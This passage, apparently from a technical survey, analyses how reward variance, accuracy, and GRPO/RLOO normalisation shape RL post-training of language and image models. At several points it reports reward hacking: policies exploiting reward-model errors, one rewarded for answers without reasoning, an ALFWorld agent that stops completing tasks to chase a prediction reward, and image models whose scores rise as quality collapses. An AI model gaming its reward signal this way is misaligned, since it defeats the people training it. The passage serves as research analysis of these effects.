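| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 0.700 | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 0.705 | 0.457 | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 0.639 | 0.474 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four reward models on the policy's answers, but it had the highest variance and produced the largest proxy gain. With RLOO, it produced the smallest true gain, so a developer who chose by training score alone would have picked the worst of the four.

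Which reward model gives the best results can also change during training. In the Pythia-2.8B experiment, the true reward levelled off sooner when training with an imperfect reward model than with ArmoRM, and in some runs it later fell as the policy exploited the imperfect model's errors. With more accurate models, the policy also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from its starting point. Variance therefore matters most for short runs, and accuracy becomes more important as training continues.

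Reward variance that starts high can also disappear during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example where this reverses the prediction based on initial variance. Suppose a policy writes the best answer (true reward 1) 0.1% of the time, a mediocre answer (0.8) 92.9% of the time, and bad answers (−1) the rest of the time. The reward variance is about 0.21. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the variance is only 0.004, so going by initial variance, the correct scores look like the better choice.

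With the correct scores, however, the policy first moves toward the mediocre answer, because it is common and scores above average. Once the bad answers are almost gone, the reward variance is at most about 0.00004, and the policy barely moves toward the best answer. With the incorrect scores, the policy moves directly toward the best answer without first moving toward the mediocre one. The paper proves that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that the answers do not share features. When the best and mediocre answers resemble each other, learning the mediocre one may help the policy learn the best one.

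The same paper reports a practical example of this in instruction following. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on prompts with two formatting requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. If the policy initially met one requirement much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both, even though this reward usually has a lower variance at the start. For example, if the policy meets the requirements independently 70% and 2% of the time, the variance is 0.057 with partial credit and 0.014 without it.

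### Does dividing by the spread solve the problem?

One could object that the size of the gaps should not matter if the algorithm rescales them. Two kinds of rescaling are common, and they cancel different things.

Normalising a reward model once over all prompts, as Razin and colleagues did, removes any shift or scaling that applies to every score, so it fully corrects a model whose scores are all a thousand times too small. It does not correct scores that are compressed on only some prompts, or increase the share of the variance that lies within prompts. Scaling up all the scores does not help either. When variance is low, the true gradient is tiny, so an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise, and scaling enlarges the noise too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the scores did not change their results.

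GRPO rescales each group separately, so it cancels much more of the difference in reward scale. Apart from the effect of ε, the compressed version of ArmoRM would give exactly the same GRPO advantages as ArmoRM itself. The main Pythia experiment therefore shows slow learning only for RLOO, and it need not occur with GRPO.

GRPO does not correct for low reward variance when the policy rarely writes a better answer. If 1% of answers score 1 and the rest score 0, about 92% of groups of eight contain only zeros, and GRPO's normalization cannot create a difference between them. In mixed groups, the update still shrinks as the within-group spread shrinks, as Bay and Yearick showed for pass/fail scores. When GRPO does scale small reward gaps up to full size, it also scales up the scorer's errors.

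Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO, but only with the four public reward models. The best reward model again differed between policies. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B produced the largest true gain despite having the lowest variance. For a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, all four models produced nearly the same true gain, between 0.274 and 0.290, although their variances ranged from 0.500 to 0.644. These runs leave out the compressed model, so they don't test the objection directly, but they show that variance was a poor guide to true gain under GRPO, at least among reward models with reasonably wide score gaps. Each group had only two answers, so the higher-scoring one always got the same advantage however far apart the scores were.

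### Using variance to adjust or choose a reward model

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the scores within each group before GRPO computes the advantages. The method maximises the variance without changing the probability-weighted average score or letting a worse answer score above a better one. The solution moves the top answers to the maximum of the scale, the bottom answers to the minimum, and any in between to a single shared value.

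Yang and colleagues' method would change the scores of four equally probable answers from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, to 0, 0, 1 and 1. The variance rises from 0.05 to 0.25, but the two best answers now tie. They report significantly more efficient training than with ordinary GRPO. The theorems about variance do not readily explain this, because GRPO cancels any uniform stretching of the scores. The method does change the pattern of the advantages, from −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 to −1, −1, 1 and 1. It turns fine-grained scores into something close to pass/fail, and so loses distinctions that may be accurate.

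Choosing a reward model by its variance alone works badly. Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train six policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of the four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, but it produced the smallest true gain for four of them and the second smallest for the other two.

Accuracy on the policy's own answers better predicted which reward model would produce the largest true gain. The most accurate model was the best for three policies and practically level with the best for a fourth. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, two models tied for the highest accuracy, and one of them was the best. The clear failure was Pythia-2.8B, where the most accurate model produced a gain of 0.131 and the best one 0.167. All four reward models had enough variance for training to progress, so the comparison provides little evidence about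 models that give different answers nearly the same score.

These results also qualify Theorem 3, because the best reward model did not always change with the policy. It differed among the three policies with about a billion parameters, but GRM-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest average true gain for all three larger policies. Its lead on one of those three was within the variation between runs.

Some newer measures change what counts as a ranking error instead of measuring variance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* ignores an error if every answer that should have lost is scored below the policy's average, because such answers rarely become more probable. The resulting measure usually predicted true gains better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, verdict accuracy had a correlation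 of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also considered whether the reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which made a high correlation with accuracy unlikely. Still, the 0.95 correlation suggests that correct verdicts reached for bad reasons are a separate problem from low variance.

A developer can also train a reward model specifically for their policy. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing a leading reward model's training recipe in one's own setup instead of downloading the model. The Pythia-2.8B results suggest including the policy's own answers in the training data. Using them for 75% of prompts instead of none raised the reward variance from 0.314 to 0.616 and accuracy on the policy's answers from 0.587 to 0.656. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers fell only from 0.762 to 0.732. Going from 75% to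 100% added almost nothing to the variance and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback answers by another ten percentage points.

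## Groups in which every answer gets the same score

When every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero, so the group can affect the update only through the KL penalty. Without that penalty it contributes nothing, although its answers took as much compute to generate as any other group's. In the experiments in *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), generation took about half the time of each training step.

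*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that when GRPO training used only such prompts, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then trained on 190 problems that the model had solved every time or failed every time, with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

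The algebra implies this result and also a stronger one, that a run made up entirely of uniform groups would never change the policy. This is because training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, where the KL penalty is at its minimum and has zero gradient. Real runs do change the policy, because few problems get the same score on every answer. A model that succeeds 512 times in a row may still fail up to about 0.6% of the time, and at that rate almost 5% of groups of eight contain a failure.

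### The same update from different causes

Eight scores of 0, eight scores of 0.6 and eight scores of 1 all produce the same update, but they call for different repairs.

If every answer fails, the prompt may be too hard for the policy, or the stored answer or the checker may be wrong. One problem quoted in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* asks what a man spent on pills over 14 days. The right total is $574, but the stored answer is 41, the cost of a single day, so every correct answer fails. In another problem, the policy's answer of 18.00 does not match the stored answer of 18. Somebody has to correct the data or the checker in such cases, because more sampling does not help.

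In *Stable-MM-R1*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) automatically look for the reason a policy fails on questions about images. If all 16 answers to a question fail, they replace the image with a text caption and try again. If the policy now succeeds, it had trouble reading the image, so they add a hint about shapes or coordinates to the prompt. Otherwise they add a key step of the solution, written by a stronger model. The hints turned about 30% of the hard prompts into ones that the policy sometimes solves, but the policy then practises an easier task than the original.

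If every answer passes, the policy may have learned to answer the prompt well, or the scorer may be too lenient to penalize the remaining faults. If every answer gets the same score in the middle of the scale, the judge or rubric usually has too few values to separate the answers, since eight different essays are rarely equally good. A pass/fail checker cannot produce a middle score.

### The probability of a uniform group

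Suppose each answer to a prompt passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G answers pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
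| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 0.1 gives the same figures as 0.9.

Larger groups are uniform less often, but they require more answers. At a pass rate of 0.99, 64 answers can form either one group of 64, which is mixed with probability 0.47, or eight groups of eight, which yield 0.62 mixed groups on average. At pass rates this close to 0 or 1, enlarging the group lowers the share of uniform groups but doesn't produce more mixed groups from the same number of answers.

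Because prompts differ in difficulty, uniform groups are more common than they would be if every prompt had the average pass rate. The curve p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex, with its lowest point at p = 0.5 and an increasingly steep rise toward both ends. If the higher of two prompts' pass rates rises and the lower falls by the same amount, their combined rate of uniform groups therefore always rises. The following sets of prompts all have an average pass rate of 0.5.

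| Pass rates of the prompts | Uniform groups, G = 8 |
|---|---|
| all 0.5 | 0.8% |
| evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 22% |
| half 0.1, half 0.9 | 43% |
| half 0.01, half 0.99 | 92% |

A training log that shows an average score of 0.5 is thus compatible with almost any share of uniform groups.

With several score levels, the probability of a uniform group is Σ p(s)^G, summed over the possible scores. If the most common score has probability P, this sum lies between P^G and P^(G−1), so when a judge gives full marks to 80% of answers, between 17% and 21% of groups of eight will be uniform. With Chen and colleagues' rubric-based scorer, described earlier, 24.5% of groups were uniform. If all their prompts had been alike, the scorer would have needed to give the same score to 82–84% of answers to produce that many. Since prompts differ, a lower share would have been enough.

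### Measured rates

In a study by He and colleagues, six Qwen2.5 models were trained on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. On average, all eight answers got the same score in 28% of groups for the largest model (14 billion parameters) and 45% for the smallest (0.5 billion). For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figure was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all correct.

These rates are surprisingly high, because He and colleagues had selected problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30–50% of the time, and at those pass rates the formula gives at most 5.8%. The pass rates during training must have been much more spread out than that, either because the policy changed or because the estimates used to select the problems were poor.

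Uniform groups were even more common in other runs. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 steps of ordinary GRPO on MATH with groups of eight and found that the scores were identical in 58.8% of them. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In two runs by Le and colleagues, uniform groups made up between 30% and 99% of a batch. They were most common at the start, when the policy failed nearly every problem, and near the end, when it had mastered many of them.

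In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools. They first removed prompts that were too easy or too hard from the single-turn data, but still only about 20% of their prompts produced groups with differing scores. Filtering once before training is not enough, because the policy's pass rates keep changing.

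### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training reasoning models, introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. The trainer samples 16 answers to each prompt in a batch and scores them. It discards every group in which all or none of the answers are correct and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this with more prompts until the buffer holds a full batch, then updates the policy.

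Every update then uses the same number of informative prompts. Without this step, if 60% of the groups in a batch of 512 prompts are uniform, only about 205 prompts contribute to the gradient, which makes it smaller and noisier.

If a share u of groups is uniform, filling a batch with groups that have mixed scores takes 1/(1 − u) times as many answers, which is 1.7 times as many when u is 40% and 50 times as many when u is 98%. *DAPO* argues that the time needed can grow by less than the number of answers, because a few very long answers usually determine how long the whole batch takes.

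In that report's main experiment, dynamic sampling raised the score of a policy based on Qwen2.5-32B from 42 to 50 on AIME 2024, the largest gain from any technique tested. However, dynamic sampling was the last of five techniques added one after another, so the gain may depend on the other four. The test also has only 30 problems, so 8 points amounts to 2.4 problems.

Le and colleagues found a smaller benefit from dynamic sampling. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH and Qwen3-8B-Base on the harder problems from *DAPO*, and compared dynamic sampling with GRPO at a similar sampling budget and at an equal number of updates. They averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

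| Model and method | Answers sampled | Updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, GRPO | 172,032 | 672 | 31.1% |
| 1.7B, dynamic sampling, similar budget | 172,032 | 320 | 30.6% |
| 1.7B, dynamic sampling, equal updates | 421,888 | 672 | 32.9% |
| 8B, GRPO | 540,672 | 1,056 | 49.9% |
| 8B, dynamic sampling, similar budget | 827,392 | 32 | 35.1% |
| 8B, dynamic sampling, equal updates | 2,859,008 | 1,056 | 49.6% |

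The 35.1% result is a poor measure of the method because the larger policy initially solved only about 2% of its problems, so the trainer used its whole budget to fill two batches. Smaller batches would have allowed many more updates. The last row is stronger evidence against the method, because more than five times as much sampling brought no improvement over GRPO.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports a poor result for dynamic sampling. Accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that filtering may remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. This explanation does not fit the algorithm, which keeps or discards each group as a whole.

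*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty, because it discards nearly all groups from very hard and very easy prompts. GRPO without dynamic sampling has the same bias, since the discarded groups would have added nothing to its reward-driven update. The two methods differ only when there is a KL penalty, because discarding a group also removes the penalty's pull toward the reference model on that prompt.

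*Reinforce-Ada* addresses this by sampling more answers to the harder prompts. At a pass rate of 1%, the first correct answer takes 100 attempts on average. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also amplifies the advantages of the rare correct answers that dynamic sampling finds on such prompts.

Rare successes can be bad examples, however. In one experiment from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a policy trained on a single hard geometry problem and was rewarded for an answer that gave the right number without any reasoning. Over 58 steps, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. For at least one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, discarding the hardest prompts did not hurt performance. It averaged 38.1% on five benchmarks after training only on problems it had solved at least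 once in eight attempts, compared with 37.6% after training on all the problems and 31.9% after training only on the unsolved ones.

Dynamic sampling can identify a uniform group only after generating it. Liu and colleagues avoid some of this waste by skipping prompts whose answers were all correct in the previous one or two passes over the data. The answers to such prompts were all correct again more than 80% of the time in single-turn tasks and more than 90% in multi-turn tasks. If pass rates had been evenly spread between 0 and 1, the figure would have been only slightly above one half, so most of these prompts had pass rates close to 1.

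### Virtual scores

Instead of discarding a uniform group, a training method can give its answers nonzero advantages. Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO; He et al.) does this by adding invented scores to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. The invented scores have no text attached, so they affect the update only through these two statistics.

AVSPO acts when the share of uniform groups in a batch exceeds a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and adapts during training. It then adds K virtual scores to each uniform group, where

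K = G · √(share of uniform groups), rounded up

The virtual scores are evenly spaced below 1 for an all-correct group and from 0.1 down toward 0 for an all-wrong group. If every answer gets the same score in 56% of the groups, a group of eight answers gets six virtual scores.

| Real scores | Virtual scores | Mean of all 14 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
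| eight of 1 | 0.86, 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 | 0.786 | 0.295 | +0.73 |
| eight of 0 | 0.100, 0.083, 0.067, 0.050, 0.033, 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.034 | −0.73 |

All eight answers get the same advantage, so the method does not rank them. It makes every answer in an all-correct group more likely and every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. The two advantages are the same size because the virtual scores are evenly spaced away from the real one in both cases, and GRPO's normalization removes the scale. Replacing 0.1 with 1 would therefore change the advantages very little.

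This also makes AVSPO unsuitable for judges that use a graded scale. If a judge gives eight poor essays 0.1 each, the formula treats them like eight perfect answers and gives each +0.73. He et al. designed it for scores of 0 and 1.

The negative sign for all-wrong groups teaches the policy what to avoid but not what to write instead. It also teaches the policy to avoid many correct steps. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check the individual steps of solutions to 500 problems, it judged 51.5% of the steps in solutions with wrong final answers to be correct. In solutions with right final answers, it judged only 6.6% of the steps to be wrong.

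An equal push on every answer is not useless, though. He and colleagues prove that, averaged over many groups, it raises the pass rate, because making wrong answers less probable leaves more probability for right ones. The strength of this effect follows from the fact that the directions that would make each answer more probable average to zero over everything the policy could write. With pass rate p,

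average direction for wrong answers = −(p / (1 − p)) · average direction for right answers

At a pass rate of 1%, the useful part of the update from an all-wrong group is therefore about 1% as strong as it would be from reinforcing right answers with an advantage of the same size. Most of the update is sampling noise, which makes the eight sampled wrong answers less likely and other wrong answers more likely, and at a pass rate of zero all of it is noise. All-correct groups have the same problem in reverse as the pass rate approaches 1. Virtual scores thus give the weakest guidance on the prompts that most often produce uniform groups.

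The reported results are much better than this analysis would suggest. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each method.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.8 | 86.3 | – |
| GRPO | 65.0 | 65.3 | 1.0× |
| Discard without resampling | 67.1 | 66.2 | 1.0× |
| DAPO | 68.3 | 65.8 | 1.8× |
| AVSPO | 74.1 | 69.7 | 1.0× |

On MATH, AVSPO's lead is far larger than the variation between runs of 1.2 to 1.6 points. But every trained policy did much worse than the untrained model on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. GRPO lost 21 points and AVSPO almost 17. Something in the training or the evaluation lowered all their scores, so the comparison may only show which method lost the least, not which would score highest without that problem. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, ordinary GRPO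 brought the same model to 74.8 on MATH-500, with 7,500 training problems instead of 500 and room for longer answers.

Another comparison in He and colleagues' paper raises a similar doubt. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, setting all the virtual scores to 0.5 gave 63.5 on MATH-500, while spacing them evenly gave 67.2. He and colleagues attribute the gain to the wider variety of scores. But the virtual scores affect the policy only through a single number, the shared advantage, which in the example above would be 0.87 with fixed scores and 0.73 with spaced ones. It is hard to see why so small a change in the advantage would raise the MATH-500 score by 3.7 points.

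### A larger advantage need not help

*Save Your Saturated Data* tests the equal push more directly. Its training set contains only problems on which the starting model got eight out of eight right, and one of its methods, zero-padding, adds k scores of 0 to each all-correct group. With the standard deviation computed by dividing by one less than the number of scores, each real answer gets the advantage

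√( k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)) )

This grows with k, so if size alone mattered, more zeros would always be better. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average score over eight benchmarks, which was 35.8 before training.

| Zeros added | Advantage of each correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| none (GRPO) | 0 | 38.7 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 32.4 |

All the padded runs did worse than GRPO, and two did clearly worse than no training. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, padding with three zeros raised the average from 28.9 to 30.7, so the push from padding is not always harmful. The results fit the view that this push carries little information and a lot of noise. AVSPO's gains came from a mixture of prompts, where groups with real differences in score could correct some of the damage. In these runs, however, nearly every group was uniform.

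GRPO itself improved the larger model by 3 points on this supposedly exhausted data. A model that solves a problem in eight out of eight attempts may still have a pass rate below 1, and an occasional failure during training produces a group with mixed scores.

### Weighting tokens by entropy

Le and colleagues' method, RL-ZVP, also raises all-correct groups and lowers all-wrong ones, but the strength of the push varies from token to token. It depends on entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy was when it chose the token. If H is a token's entropy and H_max is the highest entropy in the same answer, the advantages are

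all-correct group: α · H

all-wrong group: −α · (H_max − H)

The constant α sets the overall strength. With α at 0.1, a token with entropy 2 in a correct answer gets +0.2, and one with entropy 0.1 gets +0.01. In a wrong answer whose highest token entropy is 2, tokens with those same entropies get 0 and −0.19. The idea is that uncertain tokens are often the points where a solution could have gone another way. RL-ZVP reinforces them strongly in correct answers but penalizes them little or not at all in wrong ones, so that the policy can still explore those branches.

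An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the first part of this reasoning. In 2,460 correct solutions, they replaced either the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5% with the lowest. Replacing the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the low-entropy ones. High-entropy tokens therefore matter to the result, but their entropy does not show whether the policy chose good tokens.

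With the same number of sampled answers, RL-ZVP reached an average accuracy of 33.9% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 55.1% on the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 31.1% and 49.9% for GRPO. It also beat dynamic sampling on both models when both methods made the same number of updates. The larger model's gains include 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 8.6 on OlympiadBench, which have enough problems that these gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

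These results are the best evidence that all-wrong groups can be useful, since almost all of the larger model's groups were all-wrong at the start of training. It is less certain why they help, because penalising the most predictable tokens in wrong answers also keeps the policy's output varied, which can help by itself. A comparison with a simple entropy bonus on the same groups would show whether that variety explains the gain.

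### Adding a real difference to the group

The most successful method in *Save Your Saturated Data* replaces two of the eight answers in an all-correct group with deliberately wrong ones. The policy writes the wrong answers itself when told to solve the problem like a student with one subtle misconception. GRPO then assigns an advantage of about +0.58 to each correct answer and −1.73 to each wrong one. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 31.5 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 38.7 to 41.2 for Qwen3-4B. Three runs with the smaller model averaged 32.0, compared with 29.4 for GRPO. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.7 points.

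Two variations of this method kept the same pattern of scores and changed only the wrong answers.

| How the wrong answers arise | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution with the final answer swapped | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Solution continued from a given opening toward a chosen wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Whole solution written from a misconception | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The advantages are identical in all three rows, so the differences must come from the text. Swapping the final answer makes training penalise a whole chain of correct reasoning for a number that the policy didn't produce. This comparison is stronger evidence than the padding experiment that the policy has to learn from a real difference between answers, and that restoring the spread of scores is not enough.

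The policy writes the wrong solutions under an extra instruction, but training makes them less probable under the original prompt, where they may already have been very unlikely. Some of the training may therefore go into preventing mistakes that the policy would not have made.

Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, so the model makes mistakes without being instructed to. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for each prompt based on its history and reports better results on several mathematics benchmarks. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, a fixed increase from 1.0 to 1.5 raised the smaller Qwen3 model's score by 0.8 points and lowered the larger one's by 0.7.

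A second scorer can also separate answers that the first one scored the same. In the same experiments, adding half of a reward model's score to the correctness score raised the larger model's average to 40.2, while adding a judge's rating of how much the answers differed lowered it to 35.1. In *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) added a diversity reward, partly to prevent uniform groups. Average accuracy over six tasks fell from 72.8% to 72.6% for one 7-billion-parameter model and rose from 74.9% to 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

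Giving the second score a small weight doesn't reduce its influence in a group where every answer gets the same first score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the first score, and then divides by the spread, which cancels the weight. The second score alone therefore determines the advantages, whether its weight is 0.5 or 0.05. If all eight answers in a group were wrong, a diversity reward would reinforce the most unusual one.

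## Groups in which the scores differ by less than the noise

Groups with nearly identical scores can do more harm than groups with identical scores, which only waste compute. GRPO divides the score differences by the group's standard deviation, which scales small differences up to the same size as large ones, so it can train the policy on differences that are only the scorer's error.

Suppose the four answers that scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first example score 0.5002, 0.5004, 0.5006 and 0.5008 instead. The gaps and the standard deviation (now 0.000224) are both a thousand times smaller, so the advantages hardly change.

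| Score | Score − mean | GRPO advantage, ε = 0 | GRPO advantage, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5002 | −0.0003 | −1.34 | −0.93 |
| 0.5004 | −0.0001 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| 0.5006 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 0.5008 | 0.0003 | 1.34 | 0.93 |

If the mean is subtracted but the result isn't divided by the standard deviation, the best answer gets an advantage of 0.0003, a thousandth of the 0.3 it got in the wide group. The smaller advantage fits better with the Bradley-Terry model, in which such small score gaps mean that each answer is almost equally likely to be preferred.

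### How small the spread must be before ε matters

The squared distances of G scores from their mean add up to Gσ², where σ is the standard deviation. GRPO divides each distance by σ + ε, so

sum of squared advantages = Gσ² / (σ + ε)²

The sum stays close to G as long as σ is much larger than ε. It is G/4 when the two are equal, and it falls to zero as the scores become identical. The table shows the advantages as a fraction of their full size.

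| Spread σ | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.0005 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 0.000224 | 69% | 99.6% |
| 0.0001 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.00001 | 9% | 91% |

The second row matches the 8-billion-parameter probe described earlier, which gave nearly every answer a perfect score. GRPO would still turn the probe's scores into advantages of almost normal size.

The constant ε is far too small to filter out noise. If a judge's scores for equally good essays vary by 0.02, ε would have to be 0.02 to halve the resulting advantages, which is 200 times the larger value in the table.

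### Random error and error the policy can exploit

Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error. If the true qualities in a group have variance τ² and the errors have variance ν², then error accounts for ν²/(τ² + ν²) of the variance in the scores. This share is 50% when the quality differences are as large as the errors, 90% when they are a third as large, and 100% when all the answers are equally good. The advantages have the same overall size in all three cases.

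A single small error can also reverse the sign of an answer's advantage. If the scorer mistakenly adds 0.0003 to the second answer's score in the example, its GRPO advantage changes from −0.45 to 0.55. The same mistake in the wide group would change the advantage by about 0.001. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) proves that an error of fixed size changes the advantages more as the spread of scores shrinks.

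Errors that have nothing to do with the text mainly make training noisier, because they cancel out over many groups, but systematic errors don't cancel. If a judge adds 0.001 to an answer's score for containing a bulleted list, the bonus hardly matters when the answers differ in quality by 0.2. When they are equally good, the list alone determines the advantages, and the policy gets the same push toward lists on every such prompt.

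*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment that separates these two kinds of error. Qwen3 models learned to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. A success earned 10 points and a failure earned none. The model also earned a small reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, when its predictions of what it would observe next improved. In a group where every attempt failed, the scores differed only by this reward and an equally small penalty for invalid actions. Dividing by the spread made these differences about as large as those between success and failure in a mixed group.

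| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, with division | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, with division | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without division | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward, with division, all-failed groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Random reward of the same variance, with division | 23.4% |

The policy trained on the prediction reward learned to stay in situations it could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Reducing the coefficient to 0.03 or 0.01 did not help, because the division cancels the coefficient. The random reward also seriously damaged the policy trained on it, but that policy never settled into a useless routine, because nothing it did could raise a random score.

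Most of these settings had only one training run, but a fall from 49.5% to 1.0% is far larger than the sampling error of about 3 points. The prediction reward was added deliberately and was not a scorer's mistake, but the algebra is the same for both. Wang also found that turning off the division after a policy had collapsed did not restore it, so the normalization has to be chosen before the collapse.

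### Illusory advantage in image models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call the effect "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with groups of eight images per prompt. With HPSv2, a reward model for images, the scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, another reward model, the images grew unnaturally dark.

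HPSv2 had the smaller within-group spread and failed sooner, as the explanation predicts. But two reward models can differ in many other ways, including how easily a policy can exploit their errors.

As a group's scores get closer together, their distances from the mean shrink along with σ. The sum of squared advantages never exceeds G, so near-uniform groups do not produce unusually large advantages overall. The paper also argues that the gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ, which would be true only if those distances stayed the same while σ shrank. Near-uniform groups are harmful because error in the scores gets as much influence as a real difference in quality would.

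The proposed remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. In a control experiment, the win rates were computed from the original UnifiedReward scores instead of a new scorer. The table gives results on two benchmarks that test whether images match their prompts. UniGenBench comes from the same paper and uses Gemini-2.5-Pro as its judge, while GenEval is older.

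| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise reward model | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Switching to win rates with the same scorer accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points gained on UniGenBench; the rest came with the pairwise reward model. But the switch alone substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that relative comparison is the main stabilizing factor.

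They attribute part of the benefit to the wider spread of win rates, but GRPO cancels that spread. Win rates do limit outliers. In a group of eight without ties, no advantage exceeds 1.53, while a raw score far from the other seven can have an advantage of up to 2.65. A more accurate scorer and smaller outliers seem to explain the results better.

Pairwise comparison raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step with groups of 8, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. Reversing 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.92.

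Sun, Wang and colleagues described the problem as a biased estimate in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (May 2026). They show that, for large groups, GRPO's expected advantage contains the true advantage multiplied by 1/(σ + ε). A prompt with a spread σ of 0.01 therefore gets about 20 times as much weight, relative to its true advantages, as one with a spread of 0.2. The resulting update no longer follows the gradient of the average score over all prompts.

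They argue that removing the division is not enough, because small, unreliable differences still count in proportion to their size. Their method replaces each distance d from the group mean with

sign(d) · |d|^(1+γ)

and then divides by a standard deviation for the whole batch. With γ equal to 1, a distance ten times smaller counts a hundred times less. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.67 on GenEval with this method and 0.54 with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for images. For the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. This comparison changes both the exponent and the scale, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by each group's spread.

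### Whether text experiments agree

Text experiments only partly agree, and the kind of score explains much of the difference. With pass/fail scores, a mixed group of eight has a spread between 0.33 and 0.50. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* points out that dividing by the group's spread is then within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. Even when a pass/fail checker makes mistakes, it can't produce a mixed group with a tiny spread.

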